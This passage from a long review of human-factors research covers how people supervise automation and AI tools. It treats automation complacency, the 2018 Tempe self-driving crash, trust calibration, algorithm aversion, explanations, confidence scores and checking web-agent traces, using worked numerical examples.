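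In a decisive experiment, researchers would tell participants how often the automation fails and pay them according to their results on every task, so that the best checking schedule could be calculated in advance. The researchers would record where participants looked and compare that with the schedule at several levels of reliability. Participants who looked less often as the automation became more reliable, but still as often as the schedule required, would not be complacent. The researchers would also have to test whether participants noticed what they looked at, because people can look at a reading on schedule without taking it in.

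A claim of "complacency" should be supported by evidence about both how much the person checked and what was at stake. Accident investigators often use the term more loosely. Aerossurance cites British rail investigators who classified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that they examined. Most of what the label covers there has nothing to do with monitoring a machine.

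### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself with one person behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation of the crash as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

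The driver's job was supervisory control, so she was supposed to watch the road and the system and take over when necessary. Uber had earlier put two people in each test car, but it removed the second in the autumn of 2017.

The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not correctly predict her path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second, partly to avoid braking for false alarms. The driver received no warning during that second. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was in control.

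The design therefore left the driver to deal with hazards that the system assessed incorrectly, without alerting her to the errors. The job was set up so that waiting for an alert would have been an omission error, and she could have done it properly only by watching the road continuously.

The driver was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the impact. At 45 miles an hour, a car travels about 100 metres in five seconds. The Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

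The optimal-sampling objection is weak here. A driver could reasonably glance at a mirror or an instrument, but no sensible weighing of risks would favour watching a television programme over watching the road. The Board named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

Moray and Inagaki's point about design still applies to Uber. The Board's list of contributing factors included the company's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of adequate measures against complacency. The Board traced all three to a poor safety culture. Uber filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. The Board also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and noted that Herzberg was impaired and crossed outside a crosswalk.

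The crash also shows a limit of the 1993 experiment, in which people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. The driver in Tempe had no other urgent task, but she found something else to watch. Laboratory participants usually can't do that, and they monitor for only an hour or two with an experimenter nearby. Someone who supervises a reliable system every working day has far more chances to learn that looking away usually does no harm.

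### Following the advice of AI models

Recent experiments have tested whether people follow wrong advice from generative AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors.

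Doctors who received only correct advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, while those who received some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 21). If the wrong advice affected only the three cases where it appeared, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points.

Automation bias may not explain all of that drop. The comparison group received correct advice, which may have raised its score, and no group worked without advice. Even a doctor who ignored every wrong suggestion would have lost the benefit of a correct one. The trial shows that errors in the advice made diagnoses worse, even among doctors with training in AI, but not how many doctors would have reached the right diagnosis alone. A third group of doctors working without advice could provide that baseline, as the students who had no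 aid did in Skitka's study of cockpit gauges.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025) studied how people review AI suggestions when reporting an error creates more work. In an annotation task with 2,784 participants, some had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong. These participants engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark errors.

This could happen in two ways. Some people may have stopped looking carefully because finding an error would only bring them more work, and so become worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Others may have suspected an error but let it pass, which would mean they had raised their criterion for acting on a suspicion. Training people to recognise errors would not help this second group, because they had already noticed that something might be wrong.

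An employer could avoid this problem by having the assistant mark doubtful figures and a colleague look them up. The assistant would then no longer save herself work by deciding that a figure was probably fine. Verification would still take the colleague's time, and the arrangement would work only if the colleague did not have the same reason to let the figure pass.

Beck and colleagues also found that people's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors. Sceptics caught errors more reliably, and people with favourable views of automation accepted more wrong suggestions. The experimenters did not assign these attitudes, so the result does not show that making someone more sceptical would make them better at catching errors.

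## Matching trust to reliability

A person's general attitude to machines seems to be a poor guide to how well they will supervise a particular one. In the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues, sceptics caught more wrong suggestions. But *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes an older experiment with steadily reliable automation, in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about trusting machines caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Teaching employees to trust AI less may therefore not improve their checking, and a sceptic who redoes correct work wastes the time that the tool saved.

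### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is an action, such as sending out the draft. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. The assistant may doubt a draft and use it anyway because the meeting starts in ten minutes. She may also trust the tool and still write a short note herself because prompting would take longer.

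People can underestimate a system's reliability and still rely on it too much. The students in Skitka's flight simulation underrated their aid, yet followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. A survey of how much employees trust a tool is therefore weak evidence about whether they check its work.

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. When trust is too high, people tend to over-rely on the system, accepting wrong outputs. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not step in. When trust is too low, people under-rely on the system, rejecting or redoing correct outputs, as when some paper mill operators refused to use automated controllers.

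Trust should change as reliability changes. Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely trust follows differences in reliability. If an update cuts the assistant's tool from 95% accuracy to 70% and her trust falls only from 90% to 85%, her trust has poor resolution. They use "specificity" for whether someone trusts the right part of the system at the right time. With high functional specificity, she trusts the tool to summarise a meeting but not to work out travel times. With high temporal specificity, she trusts it less on a day when it has lost access to her employer's calendar.

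### Counting good and bad reliance

Researchers usually measure reliance by counting how often people accept or reject right and wrong advice. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu for Microsoft, sets out the four possible outcomes. The numbers below are for Checker A, the invented reader who reviewed 100 reports.

| | User accepts it | User rejects it |
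|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | Correct reliance on AI: 79 | Under-reliance: 11 |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance: 2 | Correct self-reliance: 8 |

Checker A accepted 88% of the correct outputs and rejected 80% of the wrong ones. Checker B, who needed more evidence before objecting, accepted 98% of the correct outputs and rejected 50% of the wrong ones. The share of wrong outputs rejected is the hit rate, and the share of correct outputs accepted is one minus the false-alarm rate. A and B were equally good at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, so a difference in these scores can reflect only a different criterion, meaning how much evidence a checker needs before objecting. Reporting only the rate of over-reliance, which is how often a checker accepts wrong outputs, will therefore make the more suspicious person look more skilful.

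People can also agree with a tool without relying on it. If the assistant already knows the date of a meeting and the tool gives the same date, she has not relied on it. Experimenters can separate agreement from reliance by asking people for their own answer first, then showing them the advice and letting them revise. The measure Passi and colleagues describe still counts agreement with correct advice when the person was already right, which makes people look better at using AI than they are.

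Judging reliance by outcomes can also class good decisions as mistakes. Passi and colleagues quote an example from Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who follows the AI has chosen well, even in the rare case where the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld therefore distinguish grading the outcome from grading the strategy. When the strategy is graded, reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the AI's answer when the AI can be expected to do better than they would.

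Passi and colleagues prefer this for generative AI because its outputs are often partly right and the correct answer may be unknown in advance. But the choice between the AI's answer and one's own omits the option of checking the draft before deciding.

### Why an average is not enough

Suppose the assistant's tool produces itineraries that are right 99% of the time and policy briefings that are right 60% of the time, and that four out of five drafts are itineraries. Overall, the tool is right 91.2% of the time (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 60%).

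If she believes that it is right 91% of the time, she looks perfectly calibrated, even though that figure is not right for any single kind of draft. The table applies the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, using the figures for the familiar subject, where a check takes 15 minutes.

| | Chance of an error | Value of a check if an error costs 120 minutes | Value of a check if an error costs 600 minutes |
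|---|---|---|---|
| Itinerary | 1% | 0.7 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| Briefing | 40% | 28.8 minutes | 182.4 minutes |
| Any draft, judged by the average | 8.8% | 6.3 minutes | 40.1 minutes |

She should check every briefing and no itineraries, whether an error wastes 120 minutes or 600. If she goes by the average instead, she will check nothing when an error wastes 120 minutes, and lose about four and a half hours per 100 drafts. When an error wastes 600 minutes, she will check everything and lose about 14 hours on itineraries that did not need checking.

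If she can vary how carefully she reads, she makes both mistakes at once. In the simplest version of Yin and colleagues' model, the best amount of effort is proportional to the error rate. If she goes by the average error rate, she puts nearly nine times the effort needed into each itinerary and less than a quarter of the effort needed into each briefing.

The tool's average accuracy also changes with the mix of work. If briefings become half of her drafts, it drops to 79.5%, even though the tool hasn't changed. A developer's accuracy figure has the same weakness, since it comes from a mix of tasks that may be very different from hers.

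If she tallies errors by type of task, the pattern should show up quickly, because in 100 drafts she can expect 8.8 faulty ones, of which 8 are briefings. But if briefings are also harder to check, she will find a smaller share of their errors, and the gap between briefings and other tasks will look narrower than it is.

### Giving up on a tool after a mistake

Some people stop using a tool once they have seen it fail. Dietvorst and colleagues named this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people were especially averse to an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster, according to Qi and Wang's (2026) summary in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*.

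Losing trust in a tool after it makes a mistake can be reasonable. Suppose the assistant gets a new tool that is equally likely, as far as she knows, to be a good one that is right 95% of the time or a poor one that is right 70% of the time. She expects it to be right 82.5% of the time. If its first draft is wrong, the chance that it is the good tool falls from one half to one seventh, and she should now expect it to be right about 74% of the time. If the same mistake comes after 20 correct drafts, she should still be almost sure that she has the good tool, and expect nearly 95%. The behaviour in the 2015 experiments looked like a mistake because people turned away from the algorithm even when the evidence in front of them favoured it.

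According to Lee and See, trust can rest on a system's track record, on an understanding of how the system works, or on knowing what its designers built it to do. They argue that trust based on only one of these tends to be volatile, which is one reason it can break so easily. Many users of AI tools have little more than the track record.

Aversion to algorithms also depends on the task. Qi and Wang cite experiments by Filiz and colleagues in which about 71% of participants chose an algorithm's guidance for less serious decisions and about 51% for more serious ones. This difference could be a harmful mistake if the algorithm is better than people at both, but it could be sensible if people prefer someone who can be held accountable for the decision.

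Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, studied how people react to mistakes by a tool that draws diagrams from written prompts. They showed 577 American adults ten of the tool's attempts, of which one, three or five had failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The study software then picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

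| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Half a dollar times the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Participants bid less when they saw more failures, but the average bid fell by only 22% from the first group to the last, while the success rate they saw fell by 44%. They had to write their own prompts and may have doubted that they could do it well. That would explain why all the bids were low, but not why they differed so little. Part of the reason may be that ten attempts is a small sample, so it was reasonable to give some weight to what they already believed about AI. The rest looks like poor resolution, meaning that participants didn't distinguish well between different levels of reliability.

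The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because easy failures make a tool seem unpredictable. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment also had no group that saw a perfect tool, so it can't show how much damage the first mistake does, which is the central question about algorithm aversion.

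*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) found that obvious mistakes lowered people's ratings of an AI more than less obvious ones. In the study, 33 participants viewed short image sequences from the front of a train, with coloured patches marking the people that an AI had supposedly detected. They then rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. The average rating was 95.0 when the AI had marked everyone, 66.2 when it had missed someone who was hard to see, and 53.9 when it had missed someone in plain view.

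The ratings depended even more on where the missed person stood. The average rating was 36.3 when the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks close to the train, and 81.9 when the person was far away and off the tracks. Müller had told participants that the system's only job was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. Two further experiments, each with 33 new participants, produced a similar pattern.

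These ratings combine the chance of an error with the harm it would do, and the assistant needs to keep the two separate. She is right to check more carefully where an error would be serious. But if one embarrassing mistake in a briefing convinces her that the tool is generally unreliable, she will start checking itineraries that were already correct.

The participants were laypeople who rated mistakes that Müller had created by hand, and none of them had to decide whether to use the system. People who were hard to see were also often further from the train, so participants may have been lenient towards those misses partly because they seemed less dangerous. Anthis and colleagues also found that people's stated expectations of AI fell slightly more after failures on easy tasks, but they found no clear effect on bids, perhaps because giving an opinion differs from making a choice.

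### When an aid is worse than none

People keep using bad aids even when they could ignore them and lose only the time it takes to look. Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed experiments with automation that diagnoses faults or detects signals, and estimated that people do worse with such an aid than without one once its reliability falls below about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which cites their review and another study, puts the threshold at around 75%. It adds that people do better with an aid above the threshold than they would alone, but when the aid is more reliable than they are, they would do better still by simply following it.

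People therefore seem to rely too much on poor aids and too little on good ones. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* supports the point about good aids. Participants sorted signals from noise with a very good aid (d′ = 3) that also gave a confidence level. They still performed poorly, and used the aid's help much less effectively than pairs of people use each other's.

The threshold is a poor rule for deciding whether to buy an AI tool. As with human checkers, the share of correct answers is not very informative when errors are rare. An aid that correctly classifies 75% of faulty reports and 75% of sound ones has a d′ of 1.35. If 10 of 1,000 reports are faulty, it will flag seven or eight of those and about 248 sound ones.

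The estimate also comes from aids that raise an alarm or name a fault while a person does the main task. A tool that writes the whole report saves different work and needs different checks. In the earlier model, if an uncaught error sets a person back 600 minutes, delegating a report on the familiar subject beats writing it by hand when the tool is right more than about 51% of the time. On the unfamiliar subject, where checking is slower and catches less, the tool must be right about 86% of the time.

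Even people who know a tool's error rate can misjudge when to use it. In *To Use or Not to Use*, Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025) had 508 people colour in a grid of 225 numbered squares, once by hand and once with a tool that filled the grid after a delay and got some squares wrong. Participants had to correct every wrong square. The researchers told them the delay, which ranged from nothing to 210 seconds, and the error rate, which ranged from 0% to 75%.

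The researchers then asked each participant how long they would wait for a tool with that error rate, and how many errors they would accept after that wait. They compared the answers with the best ones, calculated from the participant's own times. One participant took 180 seconds by hand and 50 seconds to fix the tool's mistakes. The tool would have saved this person time with any wait shorter than 130 seconds, but they were willing to wait only 45 seconds.

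People chose well when the tool was very good or very bad in both speed and accuracy. They used it too little when it was moderately fast and moderately accurate, which Qiao and colleagues call the gulf of impatience. They used it too much when it was fast but full of errors, or accurate but very slow. Two-thirds said they had estimated how long each method would take, but their choices were hardly better than those of the others.

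"Over-reliance" has an unusual meaning here, because these people lost time but no errors got through. Some of the apparent mistakes may also have been preferences, since about a quarter of participants mentioned fun or effort and a few found the colouring therapeutic. The calculation of how many errors people should accept assumes that correction time is proportional to the number of errors, but someone has to look over all 225 squares even if only five are wrong. The question about waiting avoids this problem because the error rate stayed the same there.

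### When a better AI makes results worse

If people judge a tool wrongly, a better version could in theory leave them worse off. Qi and Wang show how this could happen in a model of a worker who completes as many successful projects as possible in a fixed amount of time, C. Each project takes t₀ to set up. The AI then attempts it and succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the scale of the AI and α is how well scale turns into success on this kind of work. The worker spends time t reviewing the result and, if it is wrong, puts it right with probability 1 − e^(−t). The expected number of successes is

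(1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C/(t + t₀)

A longer review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows s but has to guess α, and chooses t accordingly.

The next table gives an example with C = 100 and t₀ = 1. One worker knows the true α, one thinks it is twice as high, and one thinks it is half as high.

| AI's true success rate on its own | Successes if the worker judges it correctly | Successes if the worker overestimates it | Successes if the worker underestimates it |
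|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 16% | 34.6 | 33.8 | 34.5 |
| 29% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 45.2 |

When the AI's accuracy rises from 16% to 29%, the overconfident worker does worse and has fewer successes than with no AI, because this worker now believes the AI is right half the time and stops reviewing. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox and prove that it occurs whenever the overestimate is large enough. An underestimate only slows the gains. At 50% accuracy, overconfidence does no harm, because even a worker with perfect information would stop reviewing.

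A well-informed worker in the example stops checking an AI that is wrong half the time because, in the model, a failed project wastes only the time spent on it. In general, the best review time falls to zero once the AI's success rate reaches t₀/(1 + t₀). If each failure also cancelled out nine successes, the same worker would keep reviewing until the AI was right 95% of the time.

Adding that penalty makes the paradox worse. The overconfident worker would stop reviewing when the AI was really right only 78% of the time, and would lose the equivalent of 124 successes. Working without AI would bring a net gain of about 16.

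Another assumption is that the worker gives every output the same review. Qi and Wang argue that differences between projects would not remove the basic problem. Those differences could make it much smaller, though, if the worker knew which projects the AI was bad at and spent the review time on those.

In the model, the AI's failures are also independent of the worker's. But the mistakes an AI still makes may be the ones people find hardest to see. Reviewing would then catch fewer mistakes, and a worker would lose less by giving it up.

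The paradox depends most on the assumption that the worker never learns. In the example, the overconfident worker expects 50 successes and gets 29, a gap too large to be bad luck. Qi and Wang give several reasons why misjudgements persist: results vary from task to task, new models arrive before people know the old ones well, and people often find out whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice. The third reason explains persistent distrust better than persistent overconfidence, because people who follow bad advice have a chance to see it fail. Overconfidence is more likely to persist where failures are discovered months later, or where somebody else has to deal with them.

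Employers may not always want to correct these beliefs. In the model, the firm pays for the AI each time the worker starts a project, so it prefers fewer projects and more careful reviews than the worker would choose. A worker who slightly underestimates the AI will review its output more carefully, and Qi and Wang find that telling such a worker the truth can reduce the firm's profit.

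## What makes an output easier to check

Someone who knows exactly how often a tool fails still has to check whether a particular output is wrong. Some outputs are much easier to check than others. Verifiability is how quickly and reliably a particular person can find out whether an output is right for a particular task, so it depends on the output, the task and the checker.

Suppose a report states that a rival company's sales rose by 12% last year. If the report links to the page of the company's accounts that gives both years' sales, an assistant checking it can confirm the figure in a minute. Without the link, she might need twenty. If her employer wants to know whether the rival is the fastest-growing company in its industry, she also needs the sales of every other company in the industry. If the rival changed how it counts sales between the two years, an accountant would probably notice,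 but the assistant might not.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a similar point with mazes. If an AI tool highlights a path through a maze, anyone can follow it and confirm that it reaches an exit, but following it does not show whether that exit is the nearest of three. Sometimes only one of two possible answers is easy to confirm. A path that crosses a wall is wrong, but it does not show that the maze has no way out.

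*Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines verifiability, for agents that write software, as the average agreement between a person's verdict on an output and the correct verdict. This definition rightly includes the person but leaves out how long the verdict takes. If agreement means the share of correct verdicts, the score is also high when someone approves everything unread, as long as most outputs are sound. A fairer test would give people the same time with two versions of an output, and count both the errors they catch and the sound items they wrongly flag.

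Several aids can make an output easier to check. Each reduces a different part of the effort but also requires the checker to trust something new.

| Aid | What it makes cheaper | What the checker then has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Checking one answer | That a wrong answer comes with a visibly wrong explanation |
| Confidence score | Deciding what to check | That correct answers get the high scores |
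| Citation | Finding the source | That the passage exists and supports the claim |
| Record of an agent's steps | Finding where the work went wrong | That the record, or a summary of it, is accurate and complete |
| Machine-checked proof | Checking the reasoning | The statement, the definitions and the checking program |

### Explanations

Early experiments did not establish that explanations help people notice when an AI's advice is wrong, though many AI researchers had hoped they would. The results seemed to support this hope, because people with AI advice and explanations did better than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI would have done better still without the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone classified 51% of reviews correctly, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone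 87%. The explanations might have improved people's results simply by persuading them to follow a system that was more accurate than they were.

Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people in which the AI was about as accurate as the people were. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that most influenced the answer.

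On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the highlighted words reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant improvement over confidence scores on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This looks like a change of criterion, in which people accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice without getting better at telling which was which.

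Fok and Weld think such explanations fail because they describe how the AI reached an answer without letting anyone verify that answer. In one of their examples, an AI system wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, although the review ends in disappointment. The highlighted praise doesn't show whether the review is positive overall. Highlighting can be enough to answer a different kind of question. If a reliable encyclopedia article states that Einstein was born in Ulm, a reader who sees that sentence highlighted knows where he was born.

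Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experimental tasks and judged that explanations allowed people to verify the answer in only five. Those were also the only five in which explanations clearly helped people and AI together do better than either alone. However, Fok and Weld made these judgments about studies whose results were already known. A stronger test would deliberately vary how easy the explanations are to check.

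*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

The highlighted path led people to accept fewer wrong answers on large mazes (50 squares by 50), but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. This is probably because people can solve a small maze about as easily as they can check a path, whereas on a large maze the path saves them a long search. When the researchers replaced the highlighting with written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers as often as they did with no explanation, although the directions contained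 the same information. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. These results fit the earlier cost model, in which people check when the benefit outweighs the effort.

In the most obvious version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But the researchers had built the task so that every wrong answer had a visible flaw in its explanation. A language model that has invented a sales figure can produce an equally smooth explanation for it, with no visible flaw for the assistant to find. She learns more from an explanation if she can compare it with something the tool did not write, such as the company's accounts.

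Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, a justification that people can check is enough, even if it does not describe how the AI really found its answer. They also show that checkable answers can make even a bad AI useful. Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time and an AI only 10%, but the person can always recognise when the AI is right. Together they are right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time. This calculation leaves out the time spent on nine useless answers for every good one, which in most offices would outweigh a gain of two percentage points.

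### Making people think first

An explanation doesn't help someone who doesn't read it carefully. Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick, habitual response at the moment of decision so that the person has to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement for it. In one version, they had to click to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they made their own choice first and could then revise it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

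The AI misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in about a quarter of the meals. These are the results for those meals, with the three versions of forcing combined:

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think first recovered a little less than half of the accuracy they lost by seeing wrong advice. Over all the meals, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy (57% with it and 56% without). People who had to think first apparently benefited less from the AI's correct suggestions.

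Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex but did not find the task more difficult. They also liked these versions slightly less, though that difference could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An office that lets its staff choose the tool they enjoy most could therefore miss more errors.

The benefit was also uneven. With forcing, people who said they enjoyed mental effort made the best possible swap on 11% of the meals where the AI was wrong, compared with 2% without forcing. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant improvement.

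Forcing makes people more likely to do a check, but it takes time and, unlike a good explanation, doesn't make the check easier. A 30-second wait before each of the sixty details in the assistant's report would add half an hour. She would do better to use forcing on the few claims where an error would be serious, for example by writing down the figure she expects before she looks at the draft.

### Confidence scores and citations

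The assistant would save more time if she knew which claims she could safely skip. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) estimated how much this information could reduce checking in six kinds of document work from regulated financial firms, including extracting a fund's terms, reconciling accounts and summarising long documents. Four AI models did the work in three set-ups. In the plain set-up, they only did the task. In the second, they also cited a passage and gave a confidence score for each element, such as an extracted fee or a claim in a summary. In the third, they did all of this, then reread their work against the source and corrected it.

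Ahuja calculated how much a reviewer would have to inspect, starting with the lowest-confidence elements, to leave no more than 1% of all elements wrong. Ahuja set the cutoff using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Set-up | Share to review | Combinations of model and task that stayed within the error limit | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
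| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Citations, confidence and self-verification | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Ahuja concludes that only self-verification broke the error limit, but by the paper's own counts, the set-up with only citations and confidence also broke it, in three combinations compared with four for self-verification. A difference of one is too small to distinguish the two. Self-verification did not improve accuracy, but ten more seconds of computer time would be worthwhile if it really spared a person another 5% of the reading. A separate AI critic might do better, though Ahuja did not test one.

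The 100% for the plain tool is a result of the method, which has nothing to sort by without confidence scores. A real reviewer often has other clues. For example, the assistant may know that her tool is much worse at briefings than at itineraries.

No human reviewers took part, and the calculation assumes that a reviewer finds every error in the material they inspect. In the set-up with citations and confidence, 5.2% of elements were wrong. Suppose the half that the reviewer skips contains errors amounting to 1% of all elements, and the reviewer catches 80% of the other errors. Then about 1.8% of all elements would still be wrong, well over the limit. Sorting does help the reviewer by concentrating the errors, so that 8.6% of the inspected elements would be wrong instead of 5.2%. This should slightly reduce the tendency to miss errors because they are rare.

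The confidence scores were poor at separating correct elements from wrong ones. Ahuja measured how often a randomly chosen correct element had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. The average was 63% in the second set-up. For summaries of real fund documents, it was only 52% across the set-ups that gave scores. The assistant's reports are more like those summaries than like a form with twelve fields, so similar confidence scores would hardly help her decide what to skip.

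About 93% of the passages that the models cited in the second set-up appeared in the source, but the test did not measure whether those passages supported the claims. With a citation, the assistant doesn't have to search for the right page, but she still has to read that page to check the claim.

### Letting the AI decide the clear cases

If confidence scores are good enough, an office can let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and give the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). American adults judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, and could look things up online. GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities against known answers so that, for example, about 70% of the statements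 rated at 70% were true.

For each probability x that the AI gave, they compared how often people were right after seeing x with how often the AI would be right by itself, which is the larger of x and 1 − x. When x was 0.5, the AI could only guess, while people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, the AI alone did better than people who had seen its assessment, so the best policy was to let the AI decide in those cases and leave the rest to people.

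A second experiment compared several policies. The figure for the AI alone comes from its assessments of the whole set of statements.

| Who decides | Do people see the AI's assessment? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Yes | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | n/a | 73.3% |
| The AI decides the confident cases, people the rest | No | 74.7% |
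| The AI decides the confident cases, people the rest | Yes | 74.9% |

Seeing the AI's assessment raised people's accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points when they judged every statement, but by only 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero, when they judged only the ones the AI was uncertain about. An assessment is most informative when it is close to 0 or 1, and under the second policy the AI had already decided those cases. About 57% of the remaining statements were true, so a person who knew that would learn almost nothing from seeing the AI give one of them a 55% chance of being true.

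People also made poor use of the assessments that were informative. They trusted their own judgement too much, as 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when its rating was undecided. So when people reviewed the cases where the AI was confident, they checked less carefully and overturned some correct answers. Letting the AI decide those cases cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20 and raised accuracy.

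This is good evidence for dividing the work by confidence, but only where someone has enough cases with known answers to calibrate the scores. Just outside the range that goes to people, the AI is wrong almost a third of the time and nobody checks its answer. The policy also treats all mistakes as equally bad, so an office that loses more by accepting a false statement than by rejecting a true one would have to move the cutoffs. The participants were laypeople, and professional fact-checkers might beat the AI on more of the statements.

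Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026. People would still judge 13.9% of statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but their judgments would raise accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.7%. This estimate assumes that people would respond to Sol's assessments as they did to GPT-4o's. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous answers in the database, so Sol's true accuracy is probably higher.

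### Records of an agent's steps

A true-or-false statement has one answer to check, while an agent that spends ten minutes visiting websites makes dozens of small decisions, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. Most agents keep a record of their steps, often called a trace, which a person can read afterwards.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people find errors with such records. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

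In the first study, participants used the agent for several tasks, such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task were wrong. The most common error, which happened six times, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. The record of the agent's work was available throughout, but people found it long and repetitive, and several checked it only when something in the final answer seemed odd.

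The second study tested three shorter summaries of the record: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked paragraph and 65% with the list. They also took longest with the list, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. The researchers used different tasks for each summary, so some of these differences may come from the tasks.

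Several people said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan, open the right page and still take the wrong price from it, and a flowchart leaves out that kind of detail.

In the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and compared this display with the ordinary record.

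| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
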